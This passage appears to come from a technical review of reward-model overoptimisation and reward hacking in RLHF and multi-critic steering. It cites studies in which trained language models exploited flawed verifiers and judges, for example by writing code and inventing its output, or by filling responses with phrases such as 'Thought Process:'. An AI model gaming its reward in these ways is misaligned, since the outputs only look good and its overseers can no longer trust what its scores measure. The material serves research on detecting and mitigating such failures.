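Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

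| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J. The theory also predicts that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the results were still far apart. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts different endpoints, because a weaker signal balances the pull of the reference policy sooner.

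The result applies directly to stacks. Given enough data, a critic trained on randomly flipped labels learns their average, so the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers shrinks to J times what it would be with clean labels. Squared-error boosting shrinks its votes in the same way. In a summed stack, more rounds make up for this, so ten rounds with J = 0.3 have the same total effect as three with clean labels. A replacing or residual stack has a fixed total weight, so the developer would have to raise β instead.

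### When the errors follow a rule

These results assume that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, once we know whether the answer is right, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. A systematic error does depend on them, for example on whether the response contains a certain word. A policy can learn to produce that word, which changes the error rate and therefore J.

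Suppose a summed stack has exact critics and β = 1, and half of the base policy's answers are right. The verifier rejects a random 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The accepted wrong answers are chosen at random in one version, and in the other they are the ones that contain a particular word. J starts at 0.7 in both.

| Critics | Random errors: right answers | Word-based errors: right answers | J with word-based errors |
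|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 94% | 79% | −0.06 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 57% | −0.20 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 15% | −0.20 |

With random errors, the critics value a right answer at 0.8 and a wrong one at 0.1, so right answers come to dominate. When the errors depend on a particular word, a wrong answer containing that word always scores 1, more than the 0.8 for a right answer. Accuracy peaks just as J reaches zero, as Rad and colleagues' formula implies. The formula gives whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment, but a developer who measured J only at the start would expect steady improvement.

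If the verifier accepted every right answer, wrong answers containing the word would score 1, the same as right answers. The critics couldn't distinguish the two, so accuracy would level off at 91%.

Egashira and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained models on arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rules that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Rules that accepted wrong answers did more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the accuracy with a clean verifier as 85.6%. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the verifier accepted anything containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it accepted anything containing "python".

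The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then invented its output. A lower error rate wasn't always safer either. Learning stalled when the verifier accepted answers within some distance of the right one. When it accepted only those on one side of it, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the outcome was worse.

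However, a systematic error doesn't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 tasks whose original tests consistently accept some wrong programs. A comparison group trained on the same tasks with about 105 tests per task instead of three. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two groups' pass rates on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. These programs were varied and looked like honest attempts, so there may have been no simple pattern to learn.

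Learned judges seem easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run judged by a language model in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Reward models are probably more like such judges than like unit tests, because they too are networks that respond to patterns in text. These studies trained the policy itself, though, and a stack that stays close to its base policy may not produce such extreme outputs.

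### What carries over from boosting

Early stopping can help a stack, but only if the critics learn quality faster than reward error. In the sky example, suppose each critic in the residual stack learns half of the remaining gold reward but only a tenth of the remaining reward error. Expected gold reward peaks at 0.65 after four rounds and later falls to 0.42. If the critics learn error faster, expected gold reward is only 0.22 after four rounds, and stopping there would be a mistake. Critics could plausibly learn error related to length faster, because length is much easier to detect than quality. In both cases the critics predict the reward model's scores better every round, so those scores can't show when to stop.

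Stopping late does less harm when the steps are small. In the summed stack, going from one critic to two at β = 1 cuts gold reward from 0.42 to 0.25. At β = 0.1, gold reward peaks after about eight critics, and a ninth reduces it by less than 0.01. But the developer has to train and run many more critics and still has to notice the peak, because ten small steps with no check exploit the reward model as much as one large step.

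Held-out prompts are useful for measuring critic error, but detecting reward error requires scoring the responses with something other than the reward model. Zhang did this by testing both groups with the larger test suite. For open-ended text, people could compare responses from successive rounds. If they truly prefer the newer responses 55% of the time, it takes about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If a fifth of their choices are flipped at random, the apparent preference drops to 53% and the number rises to about 2,200. More comparisons can make up for these random mistakes. But if people also believe the invented quotation, more comparisons won't help, and someone has to look up the source.

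The check may need to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals during training. In the cases where learning had stalled, using the perfect verifier every ten steps restored most of the lost accuracy. In the case where accuracy had collapsed, this only slowed the decline, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent it.

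## Stack depth and reward overoptimisation curves

How often a developer needs to check a stack against an outside standard depends on how far the policy can move before gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured that distance in 2022 in GPT-3 family models. They didn't build stacks, but they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, and deepening a summed stack moves the policy along the same axis.

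### The 2022 experiment

A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, replaced human annotators. It scored two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

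"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score for this one was positive again at 30,000 samples. The averages over many prompts are smooth, with proxy reward continuing to climb while gold reward rises, flattens and then falls.

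### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the curves were simplest when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With gold reward scaled so that the unoptimised model averages 0 and the variance is 1, the fitted laws are

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The β in these two laws is unrelated to the steering weight β.

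Under the best-of-n law, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The maximum gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) The curve is symmetrical about its peak, so gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − β log d − β. Gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak, so it falls more gradually than it rises.

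Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law still held. The reinforcement-learning law can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite.

Under both methods, β fell roughly logarithmically as the number of proxy parameters increased. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so the differences between proxies came almost entirely from β. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α is 1.3, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a d of about 5 to about 9.5. According to Lambert, larger proxies peak later and decline more gently.

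Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change gold reward, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. If this holds beyond two sizes, the divergence at which gold reward peaks depends mainly on the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve without raising the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though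 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Depth as a position on the curve

Applying these curves to a stack is an inference, and it works best for summed critics that share a target. If the critics are exact and s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under π_0, the KL divergence is about B²s²/2 for small total weights B, or for any weight if the scores are normally distributed. Its square root, d, is then about Bs/√2. With a fixed steering weight, B is proportional to the number of critics, so each critic adds about the same amount to d. Gold reward should therefore rise and then fall with depth, much as it does with d.

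Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n law, and each critic adds one unit of d. The last column shows a reinforcement-learning law with coefficients (α ≈ 1.30, β = 0.5) chosen to give the same peak.

| Summed critics | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n law | Gold reward, reinforcement-learning law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.10 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
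| 7 | 49 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 13 | 169 | −3.90 | 0.29 |

Under the best-of-n law, gold reward peaks at five critics and returns to zero at ten. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so using four or six critics instead of five lowers gold reward by only 0.1. Halving the steering weight would move the peak to ten critics, and doubling it would move the peak to between two and three.

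The coefficients in this example are invented, and the peak lies well beyond anything Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n. Their data end at 10 nats, or a d of about 3.2. Reaching 25 nats with best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt, while a summed stack gets there with five critics. This is one reason to be careful with summed stacks, because a few rounds of steering can go further than any practical amount of sampling.

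Depth also changes α. For exponential steering, the initial slope of gold reward against d is √2 times the correlation between gold reward and the critics' average score, measured on responses from π_0. This slope is the rate at which gold reward grows with B (the covariance of gold reward and the average score) divided by the rate at which d grows with B (s/√2, where s is now the standard deviation of the average score). Averaging out critic error raises the correlation. In the earlier Gaussian example, α is 0.82 with one critic, 0.94 with four and 1 in the limit. Extra critics therefore make the arch a little steeper while moving the policy along it, but they do not reduce the part of β that comes from the reward model.

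If many responses share the highest score, d is not proportional to depth, because each later critic adds less distance than the one before. In the sky example, total weights of 1, 2 and 4 give d values of 0.59, 0.89 and 1.18, and d cannot exceed 1.27 because π_0 already opens with "Sunlight" a fifth of the time. In long responses, critics from different rounds also have different targets, so they may add different amounts of distance.

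It is unclear which of the two laws a stack should follow. Exact exponential steering resembles best-of-n, since both favour high-scoring responses among those π_0 would write. PPO is much less efficient, and Lambert puts its KL divergence at about ten times that of best-of-n for the same shape of curve. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence. Critic error has this effect, so a stack of noisy critics may look more like PPO.

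For this reason they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a higher gold peak. A developer using a best-of-n curve to predict where a stack's gold reward will start to fall should probably match the stack to the curve on proxy reward as well as on d.

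Replacing, residual and pooled stacks keep the total weight at β, so they settle at one point on the curve. Adding critics can make the stack's scores more accurate, but it won't push the policy past the curve's peak unless the developer set β too high.

### The missing depth experiment

A limited search found no experiment that plots gold reward against the number of critics. The closest is the three-round test by Liu and colleagues, who recorded only proxy reward and didn't measure d. On a separate instruction-following task, their finished two-round system won 26.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, after a correction for length. This was more than the single-critic methods they tested, but the result covers only one depth, so it gives only one point on the curve.

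Han and colleagues plotted both proxy reward and GPT-4 win rate against KL divergence for their summarisation tasks, but with a single critic. Their curves are still useful for comparison, because if depth mattered only through the total weight, one critic at five times the steering weight would do as well as five summed critics.

To compare these two options directly, an experimenter could train a proxy on labels from a large gold reward model, then build a summed stack of ten critics and record d, proxy reward and gold reward after every round. A single critic with a steadily increasing weight would give the comparison curve. At the same d, the stack should do better if its critics' errors cancel, or if the later critics are more accurate on steered text. It could do worse if later critics learn exploits that the first had too little data to learn. The test needs no human annotators, and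 the critics could be small.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gold reward never starts to fall in the Gaussian example, but a single rare exploit is enough to make it fall. There are two more general theoretical explanations for this difference, one based on the tails of the reward error and the other on how well the base policy covers good responses.

A KL limit can't control heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove this by taking all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t and raising their combined probability to 1/t. This adds roughly 1 or more to the average proxy reward, because these responses score at least t. The KL divergence is about 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased.

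Suppose the share of responses scoring above t falls as 1/t³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that share to one in a thousand takes only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. With a threshold of a million, the same gain in average score takes less than 0.0001 nats. If the share fell as e^(−t) instead, the divergence needed would stay near 1 nat however high the threshold, because extreme responses would be much rarer.

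Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a developer who keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of gold reward and have a much heavier tail, average gold reward returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. At very high thresholds, nearly every response that passes does so because of its error.

Heavy-tailed errors can therefore cancel all the gains from optimisation even when they are independent of quality. But independent errors can't make the responses worse than the base policy's as long as the policy favours higher proxy rewards. Both fitted laws eventually fall below zero, and independent errors can't explain that part of the curve.

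This problem would appear early in a summed stack. When r̂ has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(B · r̂) is infinite for every positive B, so the steering formula has no exact solution. A solution exists if the set of responses is finite, but even the first few critics could push most of the probability onto the responses with the largest errors. Limiting the scores to a fixed range prevents this, but also ignores real differences in quality beyond the limits.

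The tests by Kwa and colleagues mostly point to light-tailed rewards. Besides the Llama responses, they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The rewards from a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normal, while those from Starling were ambiguous. Using the best string from their automated search 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02.

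This is why they attribute the downturn in the 2022 curves to dependence between error and quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models they tested lack. Nobody can tell from the published curves which explanation is right. For a stack, dependence is the more worrying explanation, because it applies to any reward model that is reliable on ordinary responses and unreliable on unusual ones.

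### Coverage

A reward model can be accurate on average over responses from π_0 and still be badly wrong about the responses a steered policy tends to produce. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damage this can do. It measures reward error by ε, the root-mean-square error over responses from π_0. For a policy π, the coverage coefficient C is the average of π(response)/π_0(response) over responses from π. If π produces only the best 1% of π_0's responses, in the same relative proportions as π_0, C is 100. A large C means that π_0 rarely produces the responses that π produces.

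The average size of the reward error under π is at most ε√C. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was, so its C is at most n and its average error is at most ε√n. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among the candidates, but they also loosen this limit. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a reference policy with coverage C. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

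R_max · C/n + ε√n,

where R_max is the highest possible reward. With R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 for n = 10, 0.19 for n = 160 and 1.00 for n = 10,000. The best n grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate reward model supports more samples.

Huang and colleagues construct cases with good average coverage in which best-of-n loses about ε√n, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. These are worst cases. In others, the errors may be spread more evenly, and more samples keep helping. Gold reward can fall when coverage is poor, but it won't necessarily.

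For exponential steering, the same inequality allows reward error to grow very quickly. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the steered policy's C is exp(2 · KL), so its average reward error is at most ε · exp(KL). With one unit of d per critic, this limit is about 2.7ε after one critic (1 nat), 55ε after two (4 nats) and 8,100ε after three (9 nats). Actual errors should be far smaller, and in the Gaussian example they grow only in proportion to depth. But a validation score on base-policy responses guarantees almost nothing about a stack of three critics.

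Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative to best-of-n called InferenceTimePessimism. It samples responses with probability proportional to

π_0(response) · max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and a larger β means more caution. The weight of a response grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, so no response becomes more than about R_max/β times as likely as before. With the right β, the shortfall is of order ε√C, which they prove is the best any method can guarantee.

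For a fixed β, InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows, because extra samples only make the method follow its target distribution more closely. In a test on school mathematics problems with an open reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's levelled off.

A summed stack would lose this protection, because adding critics scales up the scores, which has the same effect as reducing β. The developer could keep the protection by averaging the critics and holding β fixed. Extra computation would then make the estimates of the same scores more accurate without pushing the policy further from π_0.

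### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Neither account explains how far a given set of human comparisons can take a policy. Aouad and colleagues addressed this in September 2026. In their paper, M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget rather than the number of critics. Their main result is that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The exact upper limit combines the two earlier limits into σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. In the model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum.

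The KL budget K limits the gain in gold reward. For any quantity f, the average under a policy π is at most the KL divergence of π from π_0 plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π_0. Let f be t times the gold reward above its mean, for any positive t. Because π_0 doesn't depend on the rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ, where it is σ√(2K).

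The second part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact gold rewards of the roughly 2pM relevant responses could therefore do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of n independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n), and allowing for prompts with no relevant response gives the formula above.

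Because of the logarithm, additional data has surprisingly little effect. For σ = 1, the table shows the ceiling for different numbers of relevant comparisons and the smallest KL divergence at which a policy could reach each ceiling.

| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Highest possible gold gain | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
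| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 | 3.8 |

Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If each critic adds one unit of d, a thousandfold increase in data supports about one more critic. A stack with reward error gains less per unit of d than the gain assumed in the table, so it would be further below the ceiling at every depth.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Picking the best relevant response from this smaller set gains about σ√(2 · log(p√(2M))) when the KL budget isn't the constraint. Because log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2 when M is large. With noisy labels, they rank each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the loss from noise disappears as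 the set grows.

### Testing the limit

The experiment follows the 2022 design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. Aouad and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

For ten values of M, they optimised against the proxy on 128 new prompts, using both best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and exponential reweighting of the same samples. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation. A developer without access to the gold model couldn't find that strength, so the results describe the best case.

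They then fitted a straight line to the peak gold reward as a function of √log M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the line explained between 95% and 99% of the variation (R²). In the main test, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for one in M. When about a third of the labels were flipped, R² was still between 0.95 and 0.96. Peak gold reward grows much more slowly than the amount of data.

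The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxies about as well as one in √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two functions have almost the same shape, so ten points can hardly distinguish them. Statistical tests did favour √log M for the larger proxies with clean labels. The gold scores also weren't quite normally distributed. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, low scores were more extreme than high ones. It is encouraging that the growth was so regular even though the theorem's assumption of normality didn't hold.

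### What more critics cannot add

The upper limit applies to anything learned from the comparisons, including a stack. Ten critics may capture what the reward model learned more accurately than one, so a stack can get closer to the limit. But an eleventh critic can't raise the limit, and once a summed stack has reached it, adding critics only moves the policy further along the KL axis.

Real reward models contain information that this theorem doesn't account for, because they start from language models that have already learned a lot about good writing. They can also generalise from the responses in the comparisons to similar ones. Both could raise the ceiling, but neither is a reason to think that adding critics would. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same 2,000 comparisons left gold reward unchanged, which is consistent with this view, although they tested the training of the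 reward model and not of critics.

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their gold rewards or the prompt the policy will face, so it doesn't cover a developer who asks people to compare the steered policy's responses after each round. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, choosing pairs adaptively in this way could help only so much. All the comparisons could involve relevant responses, which removes the factor p, but M comparisons would still involve at most 2M independent responses. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling would rise from 3.90 to 4.94.

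The benefit could be larger in practice than in the model, because real responses aren't independent. Suppose a stack has begun to favour invented quotations, and people who check the sources mark them down in a few hundred comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons could learn to penalise invented quotations even in responses nobody has compared.

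## Renewing or combining the reward models between rounds

When people compare a stack's latest responses, they provide evidence about gold reward that another critic can't. Everything else in the loop comes from r̂, and r̂ alone isn't enough to identify the reward model's errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. For any quantity h that differs between responses and averages zero, gold reward could be r + h and reward error could be e − h, and their sum would still be r̂. The critics would get the same training data and the developer would see the same scores. For example, if a reward model adds 2 points for an invented quotation, the scores fit equally well whether the quotation is really worth 2 points or deserves a 10-point deduction and is overrated by 12.

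New comparisons can separate these cases, especially if they include responses that the stack has begun to favour. In the quotation example, 1,000 comparisons of base-policy responses would contain 0.2 invented quotations on average. Once three critics are summed, about 4% of responses contain one, so 1,000 comparisons of those responses would contain about 80.

### Getting more from old comparisons

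The evidence doesn't always have to be newly collected. A small reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere, and ordinary training makes it most accurate on typical base-policy responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it partway through on the same comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likelier to write. The weight of a pair (A, B) is

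[π(A)/π_0(A)] · [π(B)/π_0(B)].

With unlimited data, this produces the best reward model of that size for the current policy's responses. It would make no difference in the limit for a network that could represent the preferences perfectly, because such a network could be accurate on all responses at once.

In a summarisation test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the policy's reward model once raised this to 71.4%, and a second retraining raised it to 73.6%.

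However, most of that gain may have come from a change to the KL penalty. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also began measuring the penalty from the latest policy instead of from π_0. In a separate comparison with one random seed, PPO alone won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining reached 68.6%. They had also flattened the weights heavily, raising them to the power of 0.001 to keep them from becoming erratic. A pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4% more. So the theory is sound, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much old comparisons can still contribute.

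### Four rounds of fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, is the most thorough test of using new comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on comparisons and then trains a policy against it. Iterated RLHF repeats both steps.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a proxy reward model on these choices. The proxy had 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in others. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

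They varied what each round inherited from the earlier ones.

| Inherited | Options | Result with the smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them pooled | Pooling was best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Newest only; average or lowest score across rounds; one network with averaged parameters | Combining was no better than using the newest |
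| Starting policy | Base policy; last policy; a blend of the last policy and its own starting point | Starting from the base policy was most reliable |

When Wolf and colleagues pooled the comparisons and restarted from the base policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed every round, and the policy achieved more gold reward at a given KL divergence. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergences with every method of combining the comparisons.

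A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had 1,000 of them, as many as in the first round. The policy still did much better than in the first round and no longer collapsed at high divergence. Since the number of comparisons was the same, the improvement must come from the responses the gold model compared, which a later policy had written.

The amount of data also mattered. The fixed-size sample drew on every round but did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, whereas pooling, which gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, had a clear advantage. Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 comparisons collected from the base policy all at once, so we can't tell how pooling compares with collecting more data at the start.

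The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some levelling off is expected, because each round adds a smaller fraction to the pool and the data ceiling rises slowly. But the proxy still didn't match the gold model. Wolf and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' score distributions, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, this distance grew again once the policy had moved far enough. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

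Human annotators would probably be harder to learn from than the gold model. The gold model's scores follow one consistent standard and can't be wrong about gold reward, because they define it, whereas people may believe an invented quotation.

### Continuing from the last policy

The choice of starting policy is the closest measured relative of the choice between summed and replacing stacks. Suppose each round of training reached its exact solution with weight β. Restarting from the base policy would give

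π_0 · exp(βr̂_k),

which contains only the newest reward model. Continuing from the last policy, with the KL penalty measured from there, would give

π_0 · exp(β(r̂_1 + … + r̂_k)),

which contains every reward model so far, including those that later comparisons have shown to be wrong.

In the experiment, the policy that began each round where the last had ended accumulated KL divergence from the base policy. It overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same kind of sampled comparisons, a policy that restarted each time improved in every round.

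Blending improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. No method beat pooling all the comparisons and restarting, although Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much the policy can improve.

Suppose the same situation arises in the sky example, with exact steering. Two summed critics with β = 1 have learned from a reward model that scores "Sunlight" at 2 instead of 0. New comparisons then correct the mistake, and all later critics are exact.

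| Stack | Responses with "Sunlight" | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two critics from the faulty reward model | 75% | 0.25 |
| The same two, plus one corrected critic | 52% | 0.48 |
| The same two, plus two corrected critics | 29% | 0.71 |
| The same two, plus three corrected critics | 13% | 0.87 |
| Restart with one corrected critic, β = 1 | 12% | 0.75 |
| Restart with one corrected critic, β = 2 | 5% | 0.93 |

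The old critics slow the recovery but don't prevent it. Restarting at the same total weight as the original two critics is immediately better than adding three more.

Recovery is harder with a policy network trained with PPO than with this stack. PPO learns only from the responses that the policy writes, and the continued policy's responses became less varied during training, so a better reward model had fewer distinct responses to rank. Each round also overwrites the same parameters, so a developer can't subtract the first reward model's influence afterwards. A stack keeps π_0 intact and its critics separate, so a developer who finds that the first reward model overrated something can delete the critics that learned from it, or rescore the stored responses and retrain those critics.

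That advantage disappears if the developer never uses it. A summed stack with a large total weight also produces few alternative responses, so its later critics may have little data about better ones. The failure of the continued policies therefore suggests that summed stacks could fail too, but we can't use it to predict when.

Continuing from the last policy isn't always harmful. Ackermann and colleagues did this and also moved the reference of the KL penalty, and gold reward rose. Their penalty coefficient was 0.05, against 0.0001 in the four-round study. The reward scales differ, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the four-round study's penalty was weak enough for its first round to go far past the peak in gold reward. Continuing from the last policy may be safe if each round stops early, but the damage may be hard to reverse once a round has gone too far.

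### Retraining against known exploits

Renewing a reward model takes fewer resources if you list the habits it wrongly rewards and train it to stop rewarding them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, training a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences.

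Under ordinary training, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's result on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs from responses written during training and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the rejected response showed at least one of 20 listed habits and the preferred one showed none. They trained a new reward model on the enlarged set and a new policy against it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The new policy had found exploits that were mostly different from the first set.

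Fresh human labels might not fail in the same way. In this case, a language model judged which responses showed the listed habits, and the preferred response also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The new pairs could therefore correct the listed habits while teaching the new model the old one's other mistakes. Accuracy on test comparisons did not reveal a difference between the two reward models. It was 78.5% for the old one and 78.6% for the new one.

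Correcting the reward during training did help. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses, looked for undesirable patterns in the highly rewarded ones, and could add one penalty to a running list. A smaller model checked every response against the list, and each match subtracted half a point from its reward. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end of training.

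The method still depends on the judging model to detect bad habits, and it can penalise them only after they appear. A developer could apply the same penalties between rounds of a stack by rescoring the stored responses before training the next critic. In a summed stack, the earlier critics would also need retraining, or they would keep rewarding the habits that the new critic penalises.

### Averaging reward models with correlated errors

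Instead of improving one reward model, a developer can train several and average their scores. This reduces reward error only as far as the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of n reward models has errors with variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

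As with correlated critic errors, only the second part vanishes as n grows. With ρ = 0.5, averaging more reward models can never reduce the error variance below that of averaging two independent ones.

The table uses the Gaussian example again, with exact critics, a KL divergence of 8 nats, and a variance of 1 for the gold reward and for each reward model's error.

| Reward models | Error variance, ρ = 0.5 | Gold gain, ρ = 0.5 | Gold gain, independent errors |
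|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 3.14 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 3.21 | 3.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 3.27 | 4.00 |

With one reward model, even an unlimited number of critics couldn't get past 2.83. More reward models can, because they change the labels.

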